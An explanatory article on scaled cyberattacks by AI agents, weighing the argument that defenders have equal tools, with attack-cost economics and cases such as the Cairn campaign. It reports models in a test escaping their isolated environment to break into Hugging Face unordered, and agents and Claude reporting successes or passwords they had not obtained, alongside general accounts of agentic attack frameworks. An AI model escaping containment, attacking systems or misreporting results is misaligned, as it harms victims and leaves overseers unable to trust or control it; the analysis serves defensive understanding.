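# Scaled attacks by AI systems and the argument that everyone has the same tools

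## What a scaled attack is, and what the equal-tools argument claims

A scaled attack is a campaign that aims the same automated effort at a very large number of targets, at little extra cost for each one added. Spam and computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) are decades-old examples. AI systems can now also read unfamiliar code, choose what to try next and write messages that fit the reader, which used to require a person's time. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier et al., 2025), published on the blog Schneier on Security, says that AI agents already hack "at computer speeds and scale". In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a very similar warning, as reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate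 Moot* (Uren, 2026).

The equal-tools argument, a common reply to such warnings, is that AI attacks at scale do not raise the threat much because others have the same AI. "Others" sometimes means human criminals and sometimes means the people who defend computers and the public. These are separate arguments with different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

### The basic terms, in one dental practice

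For example, a dental practice with six staff might let patients book appointments on a web page. The page runs on software bought from a small company, and about four thousand other practices use the same product.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Suppose the booking page, under certain conditions, shows a visitor somebody else's records. The flaw may go unnoticed for years. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, in this case a procedure that reliably brings up those records. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The software company writes the patch, but the flaw remains usable at each practice until that practice installs it.

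The practice's attack surface is all the points at which someone could attack it, including the booking page, the receptionist's inbox, the wireless router, the card terminal, the laptop that the dentist takes home and the software company's servers. The term usually comes up in complaints that defenders are at an unfair disadvantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that defenders have to secure the whole of a vast attack surface, while attackers need to succeed only once.

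An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using software tools, with little or no human direction. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has nearly the same definition. The practice might itself use an agent to fill next week's cancelled appointments. The agent would look through the calendar, write to patients on the waiting list, read their answers and change the bookings. An ordinary chatbot would only draft the letter. An attacker's agent differs only in its goal and tools, and it goes through the same cycle of trying something, reading the result and choosing the next step.

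A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The practice manager could run a small one on a computer in the back office, and no patient data would leave the building. A fraudster can do the same, and no company can then monitor the model's use or cut off access to it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can refuse requests and close accounts.

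### Where the line runs between scaled and targeted

In a targeted attack, the attacker puts skilled effort into one chosen victim. Someone who wants a particular politician's dental records might spend weeks studying the practice that holds them. A scaled attacker runs one exploit against all four thousand users of the practice's booking software, with no interest in any particular one. Each additional victim takes weeks of work for the targeted attacker and almost none for the scaled one.

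Suppose a thousand practice managers each receive a phishing message, which tries to trick them into giving up a password or other sensitive data. Each message greets its recipient by name, mentions the practice's recent move or its new hygienist, and imitates a supplier the practice really uses. The messages all look targeted, but the definition above doesn't depend on how they look. If an AI system did the research and wrote all the messages from one operator's single instruction, one more message would cost a few cents, and the campaign is a scaled attack. If a fraudster spent a year researching and writing them by hand, they are a thousand targeted attacks. Some cases are mixed, such as when an operator spends ten minutes checking each message, so the distinction is a matter of degree. The recipients can't tell which kind they have received. Tailoring used to be decent evidence that someone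 had picked them out, because it took labor.

Variety also gives attackers more chances to get past a target's defenses, regardless of how convincing each message is. Andrew Lohn points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) that worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) scale extremely well but repeat the same attack. Defenses that stop one attempt will typically stop the others. AI could produce attempts that are both numerous and original.

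To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose all thousand practices use the same mail filter, and any given wording has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it. If the attacker sends a thousand identical messages, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all arrive, and otherwise none does. If the attacker sends a thousand independent wordings, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The average number of messages that arrive is one in both cases, but the attacker is far more likely to get at least one through by varying the wording. Messages from a single model will share some patterns, so a real campaign would fall somewhere between the two.

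### Three kinds of attacker

An attacker may be a human without AI, a human directing AI, or an AI system that no human told to attack. Much confusion about AI attacks comes from comparing the wrong two of these.

A human attacker without AI relies on skill and ordinary programs, while one who directs AI chooses the aim, leaves some or nearly all of the work to the model, and may have no skill at all. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), on Schneier on Security, Schneier expects people to share small, freely available models as they once shared "script kiddie" tools. A script kiddie is someone who runs other people's attack programs without understanding them.

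For a long time, an AI system that attacks without instruction was only a forecast. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier wrote that AI systems would be "used to hack us" and, separately, that they would "themselves become hackers". In a companion essay, *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), he predicted that AI systems would change the speed, scale and scope of hacking. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no report of a real attack that an AI system had carried out alone from start to finish.

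In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's employees had not directed this and did not know of it for several days, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. People had asked the models to hack, since the test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. But nobody chose Hugging Face as a victim or told the models to attack any outside system, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The case therefore counts as an attack that no human ordered, though it is a borderline one.

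### The argument from scale

The argument from scale has two premises, that AI lets one operator run very many attacks and that more attacks mean more harm if defenses stay as they are. It follows that AI raises the harm unless defenses improve.

The first premise rests on the claim that human labor has been the bottleneck in attacks. Bengio and colleagues reason that full automation would remove it and could let attackers work at a much greater scale. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that the agents need not be expert hackers. They can scan systems, test for flaws and follow up partial successes in parallel, and the campaign can be worthwhile even if many attempts fail. Hugging Face, writing as a victim, likewise says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that such tooling lowers the cost of running a broad and patient campaign. Its staff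 wrote the disclosure before they knew whose models had broken in.

The second premise is close to arithmetic. The harm from some type of attack is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from a success:

H = N × s × L

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a skilled human has time to attack 40 dental practices in a year and gets into one in twenty, which makes two breaches. An AI agent tries all 4,000 and gets into only one in a hundred, which still makes 40 breaches. The argument needs N to grow by a larger factor than s shrinks, which can happen without AI being a better attacker than a person. The condition "if defenses stay as they are" rules out a fall in s caused by the defenders.

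### The reply in its two versions

The human-attacker version of the equal-tools argument assumes that an AI attacker can do nothing that a human with the same AI could not. If so, AI systems that attack on their own add little to a world in which criminals already have AI. This is a claim about marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what was already possible without it. Such a claim depends on its baseline, which here is a human directing AI. It does not cover how much more dangerous that person is than a human without AI, and the "one operator" in the argument from scale may well be a human directing AI. Someone could therefore accept the human-attacker version and still think that AI has made attacks at scale much worse.

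People rarely state this version outright, but several have come close. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary entry at the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run service that tracks attacks, concluded that the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", were new in the July incident, and "not the moves it makes". Experts whom CTV News consulted in August 2026 likewise said that AI was helping criminals carry out existing techniques faster, not inventing attacks of its own. Joshua Saxe, who writes on AI and security, uses a still lower baseline in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), where he argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already get into any organization it likes by traditional means.

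The defender version has three premises:

1. Defenders get the tools in time.
2. Defenders can use them as well as attackers can.
3. Equal gains on the two sides cancel out.

For the dental practice, the first premise means that the practice, or more likely the company behind its booking software, has comparable AI before attackers have done their damage with theirs. The second means that somebody there can use it to find the flaw, write the patch and get four thousand practices to install it. The third concerns what scholars call the offense-defense balance, or how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend, once both sides are using AI. In the invented example, harm returns to its old level of two breaches only if the defenders' AI cuts the agent's success rate from one in a hundred to one in 2,000. The conclusion needs all three premises, so the argument does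 not cover defenders who get excellent tools a year late, or who get them at once but have nobody to run them.

The defender version leaves both premises of the argument from scale standing. What it denies is that defenses will stay as they are.

This version of the argument has many more supporters than the one about human attackers, and many of them spoke up in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's staff had tried to analyze the break-in with closed models, but these refused to handle the attack data, so the staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Meanwhile, the US government was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's site, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by early August. The companies wrote that where attackers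 use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had already said that AI safety would come with "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that three days after the letter, 37 companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open defensive tools, and that they too argued against denying defenders capable open systems.

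The view also has support beyond firms with an interest in open models. OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed, has also called for more defenders to have AI with cyber skills. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI helps attackers find flaws faster and helps defenders find and patch them faster, and that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for as long as they wait for the best tools.

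Saxe goes further than the claim that the two sides' gains cancel out. He thinks defenders may gain more than attackers because they are far more numerous, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He says this depends on who adopts the capabilities, how, and how fast.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the open letter on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter, but not with the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite was at least as likely. Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei was partly answering the charge that he wanted open ones banned to protect that business. Many of the signatories build or depend on open models. Amodei's paraphrase is stronger than the letter's wording. The signatories had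 written that defenders need comparable models and that open models broaden what defenders can do, and both claims could be true even if attackers gain more.

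## Why cheaper attacks mean more attacks

The argument from scale assumes that attackers will make many more attempts once AI makes each one cheap. The price of an attempt may hardly matter to a spy agency that wants one ministry's files. But a criminal who attacks for money won't target anyone who costs more to attack than the attack brings in, and by that reasoning most people and most small firms have not been worth a skilled attacker's time.

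### The break-even condition

An attack pays, on average, when the chance of success (p) times the value of the victim (V) exceeds the cost of the attempt (C):

p × V > C

Value here means what the attacker can get from the victim, which may be much less than the victim loses. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley uses the same condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), and adds that the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money, as well as the break-in itself.

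Suppose one attempt in twelve succeeds. If each attempt takes $2,000 of skilled labor, the attacker spends an average of $24,000 per success, so it is profitable to attack only victims who would yield more than that. If an AI agent makes each attempt for $4, the threshold falls to $48. Even if the agent were a much worse hacker than the human and succeeded only once in 120 attempts, the threshold would be $480.

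How many more targets become worth attacking depends on how value is spread among them. Suppose there are a million potential victims. The richest is worth $24 million to an attacker, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. About 1,000 of them are worth $24,000 or more, and about 500,000 are worth $48 or more. If cheaper attempts lower the minimum worthwhile value from $24,000 to $48, the number of targets worth attacking grows by a factor of 500.

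The money available grows far less than the number of victims. In this example the first 1,000 victims are worth about $180 million together, and the next 499,000 only about $150 million, or $300 each. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives diminishing returns as one of several reasons to doubt that automation will bring a matching rise in successful attacks. Attackers eventually run out of easy machines to hijack, and of employees they can learn enough about to write a convincing scam email. This is a good argument that attackers' income will grow slowly, but a weaker one that the least valuable targets will be spared, because at $4 an attempt the attacker still makes a profit on them. Cheaper attempts could therefore produce many more victims without making criminals much richer.

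### Why most people escaped harm

Herley had used this reasoning earlier, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), to explain why only a small fraction of the close to two billion people using the internet seemed to come to harm each year, even though many of them didn't take basic precautions. His explanation rests on the difference in cost per victim between scaled and targeted attacks, which he calls scalable and non-scalable.

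One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could reach 386 people for that money. To match the spammer's revenue, she has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person. Better messages won't close that gap. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16 percent of recipients and personalized ones 72 percent, which is only 4.5 times as many. So she has to pick people who are worth far more than average and whose value she can see from outside, which leaves everyone else safe from her even if their passwords are bad.

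Herley calculated that personalizing the campaign would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message. An AI model that writes a tailored email for one cent costs 500 times that, so it would have been too expensive for this campaign. AI makes tailoring profitable when the average recipient is worth much more to the attacker, for instance in offices that pay suppliers' invoices.

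Picking profitable victims is hard in itself. Herley's 2016 paper treats it as a screening problem, like testing for a rare disease. Suppose one potential victim in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover the costs. The attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without. An attacker without such a sign has to leave even the profitable victims alone.

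Cheap attempts remove much of this protection. Suppose each successful attack earns $40,000. At $2,000 an attempt, the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. At $4 an attempt, the attacker needs only one in 10,000, which is the success rate from picking victims at random. Below $4, attacking everybody is profitable.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines attacks from the mass attacker's side. Security is only as strong as its weakest link when one determined attacker studies one victim. A mass attacker instead picks a single method and tries it on everybody, so the profit depends on how well the method works on average. If most people take enough care to make the method unprofitable, criminals drop it, and careless people are spared too.

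Their best-known example is using a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1 percent of customers do this, and a program could discover the dog's name for 1 percent of people and the bank username for 1 percent. An attacker would then get into one account per million people tried. Anyone can think of this attack, so suppose 100 criminals try it and share the proceeds. If each account holds $100, each criminal's expected gain per person tried is a ten-thousandth of a cent. An AI agent that researched people's dogs for a cent per person would spend 10,000 times what it earned, so AI is still far too expensive to make some attacks like this one profitable.

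But the crowd protects people only while it is expensive to tailor attacks to each person. Florêncio and Herley's attacker uses one method on everybody because studying people individually would cost far more per person. An AI agent can try a leaked password on one person and attack the next through an unpatched router. Where this tailoring becomes cheap, each person's own weakest link matters again, and other people's carefulness no longer helps.

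A further objection is that attackers compete. If the 100 criminals in the password example all have the same agents, they will find the same unlocked accounts. A panelist quoted by the Golden Gate Institute describes this happening with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. When a cheap new exploit appears, attacks spike, and within a couple of weeks the gangs have "used up" the vulnerable victims. Herley also notes that mass production drives down the price of stolen passwords and hijacked computers.

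Competition does cut each criminal's earnings. If 100 attackers share every victim, the bar in the first example rises from $48 to $4,800, which will deter some of them. That is still well under the $24,000 bar at the old price of an attempt, which the same crowding would have raised to $2.4 million. Victims gain little from this competition while the attacks continue, because they lose the same amount however many attackers share it.

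### The shortage of skilled attackers

Florêncio and Herley wrote about individual users. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) make a related argument about "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19 percent had given staff security training in the past year.

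The next edition of the survey, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, found mixed progress. Among micro businesses, such as a dental practice with six staff, the share requiring two-factor authentication rose from 35 to 43 percent. Among small businesses, the next size up, the share that had done a security risk assessment fell from 48 to 41 percent.

Most such firms have nonetheless got by. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a constant shortage of skilled attackers. Before AI, an intrusion needed human judgment at many steps, from choosing the target to moving through an unfamiliar network. People who could do that work could often earn a comfortable, legal living in software. A manager who spent little on security was therefore making a fairly reasonable bet that nobody would bother to attack.

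Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, calls the same condition "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale*. Its example is a software company with 50 employees. Expert intruders leave the company alone mainly because they have more valuable targets, not because it is well defended.

The survey figures show that many firms are poorly defended, but not that a shortage of attackers kept those firms safe. Attackers may have held back for other reasons, such as fear of provoking a government. Murphy and Stone reply that attackers are bad at predicting how much damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, later said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages. Murphy and Stone add that restraint is harder to keep up as the number of attackers grows.

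They expect AI to end the shortage in two ways. A skilled attacker can have an agent run one attack while starting another, and people with no training can attempt attacks that used to require it. One of the two authors had some experience of the first kind of help. While building a test of hacking ability, he exploited several serious, publicly described flaws within hours, using a 2024 model, the descriptions and the software's change history.

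AI may not reduce the cost of risking arrest. If each attempt carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a prison sentence that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid, that risk adds $10 to the cost of every attempt. This makes almost no difference to a $2,000 attempt, but it raises the cost of a $4 attempt to $14 and the minimum value of a worthwhile target from $48 to $168. As other costs fall, the risk of arrest makes up more of the total, so policing may matter more for cheap attacks than it did for expensive ones.

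Murphy and Stone predict that AI will weaken this deterrent too. Investigators identify attackers partly by their habits, such as the malware they reuse, the hours they work and the way they name files. An agent can write fresh code and work around the clock, which leaves fewer of these traces. Murphy and Stone also expect investigators to develop new methods eventually.

### What an attempt costs with AI

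Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes judging models by the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The break-even condition can be rearranged to use this measure, so that an attack pays when its expected cost per success, C divided by p, is less than V.

A leading model solved one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused encryption scheme, in only 1.7 percent of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. On a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16 percent of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum.

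The measure suits an attacker who has many targets and can fail without consequences. Irregular says it fits poorly where a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes the way in, as when a state's hackers target one closely watched system. The tests also did not reproduce the defenses and monitoring of a live network, which would raise the cost of each success.

In another study, Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three models from 2025 attacked ten laboratory websites with flaws copied from real incidents. They succeeded against nine, at an expected cost of less than $10 per success and often less than $1. The study lists bounties of $2,000 to $27,500 for the real flaws behind seven of those nine.

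The comparison favors the agents, which were told that each site had a flaw and received clear proof when they exploited it. When the researchers gave them the whole collection of sites without naming a target, the agents solved fewer challenges and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The figures also leave out the cost of building the agent and of any human help. In a real investigation of a break-in at a company's server, an agent worked for an hour and found nothing, while a human found the entry point in about five minutes. Later models are stronger, but attackers still bear the costs that the figures omit.

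Cheap labor also changes which software is worth attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a formula close to the one above:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The last term is mostly a fixed cost. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but far more than a thousandth as much. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software, as have the researchers who find and report flaws. Neither group would have had much interest in booking software used by 4,000 dental practices.

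Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions (small add-on programs), each with fewer than 1,000 users, to see whether a model could do this neglected work. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these reports by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They wrote to the developers, and only one answered.

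Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack was not yet profitable. Companies with millions of users were paying an average bounty of $501 for a common type of web flaw, so a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users was unlikely to be worth much. The model also couldn't produce working exploits. But the obstacle was now cost, which was falling fast. GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords in emails than the original GPT-4 had been at its launch, and it cost less than a hundredth as much.

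### Turning access into money

All of this may matter little if breaking in was never the hard part. Herley argues that criminals find it much harder to turn access into money than most people suppose. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a money mule, someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule can be used for only one or two transfers before the bank catches on. Because mules are scarcer than stolen passwords, their supply limits the number of thefts, and even ten times as many stolen passwords might not lead to any more.

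How far this protects small victims depends on the kind of bottleneck. Suppose that cashing out takes $500 of human work after each successful break-in. The bar in the first example then rises from $48 to $548, which still leaves exposed most of the mid-value victims who had become worth attacking. But if the supply of money mules is fixed, however much they are paid, extra break-ins bring in no more money, and criminals will save the mules for the richest accounts. The Golden Gate Institute makes the general point that automating one step of an attack shifts the limit to another, such as laundering the proceeds or hiring people who can exploit the access.

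Some crimes avoid the mule problem. Carlini and colleagues note that Bitcoin has made illicit payments easier. Ransomware victims send the money themselves, in a form no bank can reverse, though the gang may still have to launder it.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a smart contract can take money directly, because these contracts are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. *CyberChainBench* (2026) measured how well AI agents could exploit past flaws in such contracts in an isolated test environment. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 percent at $0.37 a case, Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 percent at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2 percent at $14.92. DeepSeek V4's exploits yielded $44.7 million within the test. An attempt on a smart contract costs so little compared with the possible takings that price can hardly be what holds attackers back.

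AI might also let attackers make more money from each victim they have already reached. Ransomware attackers treat all victims alike because a person would take too long to search each victim's files for something more valuable. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do this reading, using half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees, one employee at a time, and asked it to describe the people each employee wrote to. The model correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Processing all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, so this attack was not profitable at 2025 prices either.

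In another test, a model took over a session on a bank's website and entered a $500 transfer, at a cost of about $3. The bank normally asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, which would have stopped a real theft. Making attacks cheaper doesn't weaken this check, which protects careless customers as well as careful ones.

An attack that earns the attacker little can still cause large losses for everyone else. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom for each. According to Murphy and Stone, it caused more than $4 billion in economic losses while the attackers' Bitcoin address received about $250,000, or roughly $16,000 of damage for every dollar collected.

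## What AI agents have done in real attacks and in tests

In fall 2026 a Chinese-speaking criminal used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, with about $5,000 worth of AI. That is roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success, with about one attempt in twelve succeeding. These figures almost exactly match the made-up ones in the first break-even example above. This is the best-documented scaled attack by AI agents so far, because the attacker left the control panels open to anyone on the web.

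### The Cairn campaign

In September, the Israeli firm Gambit Security recovered a server that criminals were using to attack online marketplaces. It held several agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that coordinate AI agents to probe and break into computer systems, including a free one called Cairn that has a web-based control panel. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, then searched the web for Cairn panels that anyone could open. In *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026), he reports finding more than 20 that criminals were probably using. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects between them, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operation.

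An operator gives Cairn a target and a goal. The agents post what they discover on a shared board and use it to decide what to try next. A person can add hints along the way but doesn't have to.

This attacker contributed very little. The instructions on tactics came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report. Software probably supplied the targets too. In a typical task that Fagerland reproduces, the listed online shops are in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, have traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and have already been confirmed by a program to take orders. This is a cheap version of the screening that Herley thought difficult. The attacker looked for a sign of value that is visible from outside, which didn't have to be very reliable because each attempt cost only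 $4.

A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. If the failed attempts took as long, the agents worked some 27,600 hours in about three weeks, which is 15 years of full-time work for one person. This is only a rough guide to how much labor $5,000 now buys, because the failed attempts may have been shorter and a skilled person might have given up on many of these sites within minutes.

Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that some of the agents' work impressed him. In one case they found no flaws in a large company's main public application, so they looked for the company's other systems and got into one after hours of trial and error. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he said. He sees the campaign as evidence that commercially available agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help. As late as February, Bengio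 and colleagues knew of no such case. A human still ordered these attacks, unlike the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Reuters independently reviewed the attacker's Cairn records, identified the victims and contacted them. The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Their replies suggest that "broke into a company" overstates some of these cases. SharkNinja said the attack hit a standalone site with only product support information. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and Cummins was investigating a report about a website that an outside vendor runs for it. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the other victims didn't answer. Reuters could not determine how much data the attacker took.

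The true success rate could be higher or lower than reported. Some of the 1,200 attempts may still have been running when Reuters counted them, in which case the final share of successes would be higher. But the agents wrote the records themselves, and agents sometimes report successes they haven't had.

The cost is a little more certain. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives NorForge's estimate of around $5 per project, which is consistent with the total. That figure covers only the use of the AI models, apparently a mixture of China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. The attacker also had to rent servers, build the system that supplied the targets and spend some time on the work.

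It is also unclear whether the campaign has made any money. Fagerland thinks the aim was to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and profit from it later. Herley considered profiting from access the hardest step. One other Cairn user had got further and stolen a trove of credit card data, and another had told agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Cairn's author has said the program was not designed for attacks.

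### How much of the work people still did

No other campaign has such complete figures. The best-known earlier one is a spying operation that Anthropic described in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes the AI as following a script while running the attack itself, from mapping the targets' systems to analyzing intelligence.

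Claude also overstated its results in that operation. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work. Someone therefore had to check its reports, which limits how far a spy agency can leave such work to a machine. False reports matter less to a criminal with 1,200 targets, who can move on to another target.

The GTG-1002 campaign had 30 targets and the Cairn campaign had 40 times as many, but the difference doesn't measure a year's progress because GTG-1002 was a spying campaign. Spies choose organizations for the secrets they hold, so they would gain nothing from attacking a thousand online shops.

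Gambit Security documented two criminal cases in the months before the Cairn discovery. In August it reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool owned by SpaceX, to break into seven organizations. In September it reported that attackers using AI agents had broken into 25 companies and stolen at least 600,000 credit card records, which criminals can sell. Claims Journal does not give the number of failed attempts in either case, so the success rates cannot be calculated from its coverage. On 6 October, Knudsen (2026) reported in the Norwegian news article *Brukte KI til å angripe 100 selskaper* that, according to Gambit, an automated campaign against 100 companies was still under way.

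The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI studied three attackers who had targeted Japan and found that AI had played a very different part in each campaign. The most automated attacker used CyberStrikeAI, a framework that divided the work among 44 agents, from the first survey of a target to the final report. In a short period in October, the framework tested at least 19 organizations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. TrendAI describes this activity as validation, so the attacker may have broken into fewer organizations than the agents probed. The attacker had also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

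In another of the campaigns, which lasted 24 days in August and September, a human led the attack and used a language model to plan faster and develop tools. The attacker stole land and business records, login details and emails, in one case from a mapping server that still had its default password. The attacker also targeted other people's AI services, apparently to get large amounts of computing capacity cheaply. Attackers who steal AI access pay even less than the list prices that estimates like Fagerland's $5,000 are probably based on.

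The remaining attacker was experienced, had run at least six campaigns since January, and used AI only to write tools and scripts. All three campaigns used AI, but only the one with 44 agents resembles a scaled attack in which AI replaces human labor. TrendAI found no sign that the campaigns shared an operator, and doesn't know which models the attackers used. It thinks AI lets attackers do more work, but that the work is still looking for systems left unsecured.

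ThreatBook, the owner of CyberStrikeAI, discontinued the open-source version in November because of such abuse. Independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

### Whose attacks come to light

Most of these accounts exist because an attacker was careless. Fagerland read panels that their owners had left open, TrendAI studied exposed servers, and Gambit recovered a server that criminals were still using as a base. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the Cairn panels and remarks that state attackers presumably know how to secure a dashboard. Competent criminals presumably do too, so the known cases may understate what AI can do for a careful attacker. They may also exaggerate how much attackers in general rely on AI, because an attacker who leaves the whole job to a ready-made framework is probably more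 likely to leave its control panel open than one who works by hand.

The firms that publish these cases have a commercial interest in making them seem serious. NorForge, Gambit, TrendAI and Palo Alto Networks sell protection to companies worried about AI attacks, and Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful. This is a reason to distrust adjectives like "landmark" and to be careful with claims that nobody else has checked. The Cairn figures are better supported than most, since a news agency examined the records and several victims confirmed that there had been an incident.

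Even if every firm were disinterested, a record of a break-in wouldn't show whether the same website would have been broken into without AI. People have run automated scans for factory-set passwords for decades, and some of the 100 companies may have had earlier intruders who used no AI. The Cairn campaign shows what one person achieved with $5,000, but not how many victims AI added.

### The British agency's account

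The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, sees cases from many sectors and has no product to sell. On 24 November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by an incident handler, a data scientist and David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. They reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, and attributed the rise to agentic offensive frameworks, most of which began as tools for authorized security testing.

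Artex was the framework attracting the most attention at the time. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have also used it in South Korea and Japan. The NCSC also named Cairn and four others, but said that such tools come and go and that what they have in common matters more than which one is popular.

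*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares a human attacker with an AI agent with a framework. The agent can go from discovering a weakness to exploiting it in minutes. It tries every entry point and every password it finds, where a person would get bored or guess which ones matter. When an attempt fails, it reads the error message and adjusts at once. It is also cheap to run against many targets, which the NCSC attributes to capable open models and to illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

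The agency's figure of minutes is consistent with the 23 hours that a successful Cairn intrusion took. The agency's figure covers only the time from the discovery of a weakness to its use, while the 23 hours include the search for a weakness, during which an agent may try many things that don't work.

The agency compared agents with people who lack these tools, which is the lower baseline for marginal risk. It found no new kind of attack and no new weaknesses, and the agents ran ordinary security tools that a typical attacker could already get. Some attacks knocked services offline, and others gave the attacker a foothold inside the network from which agents or people could continue.

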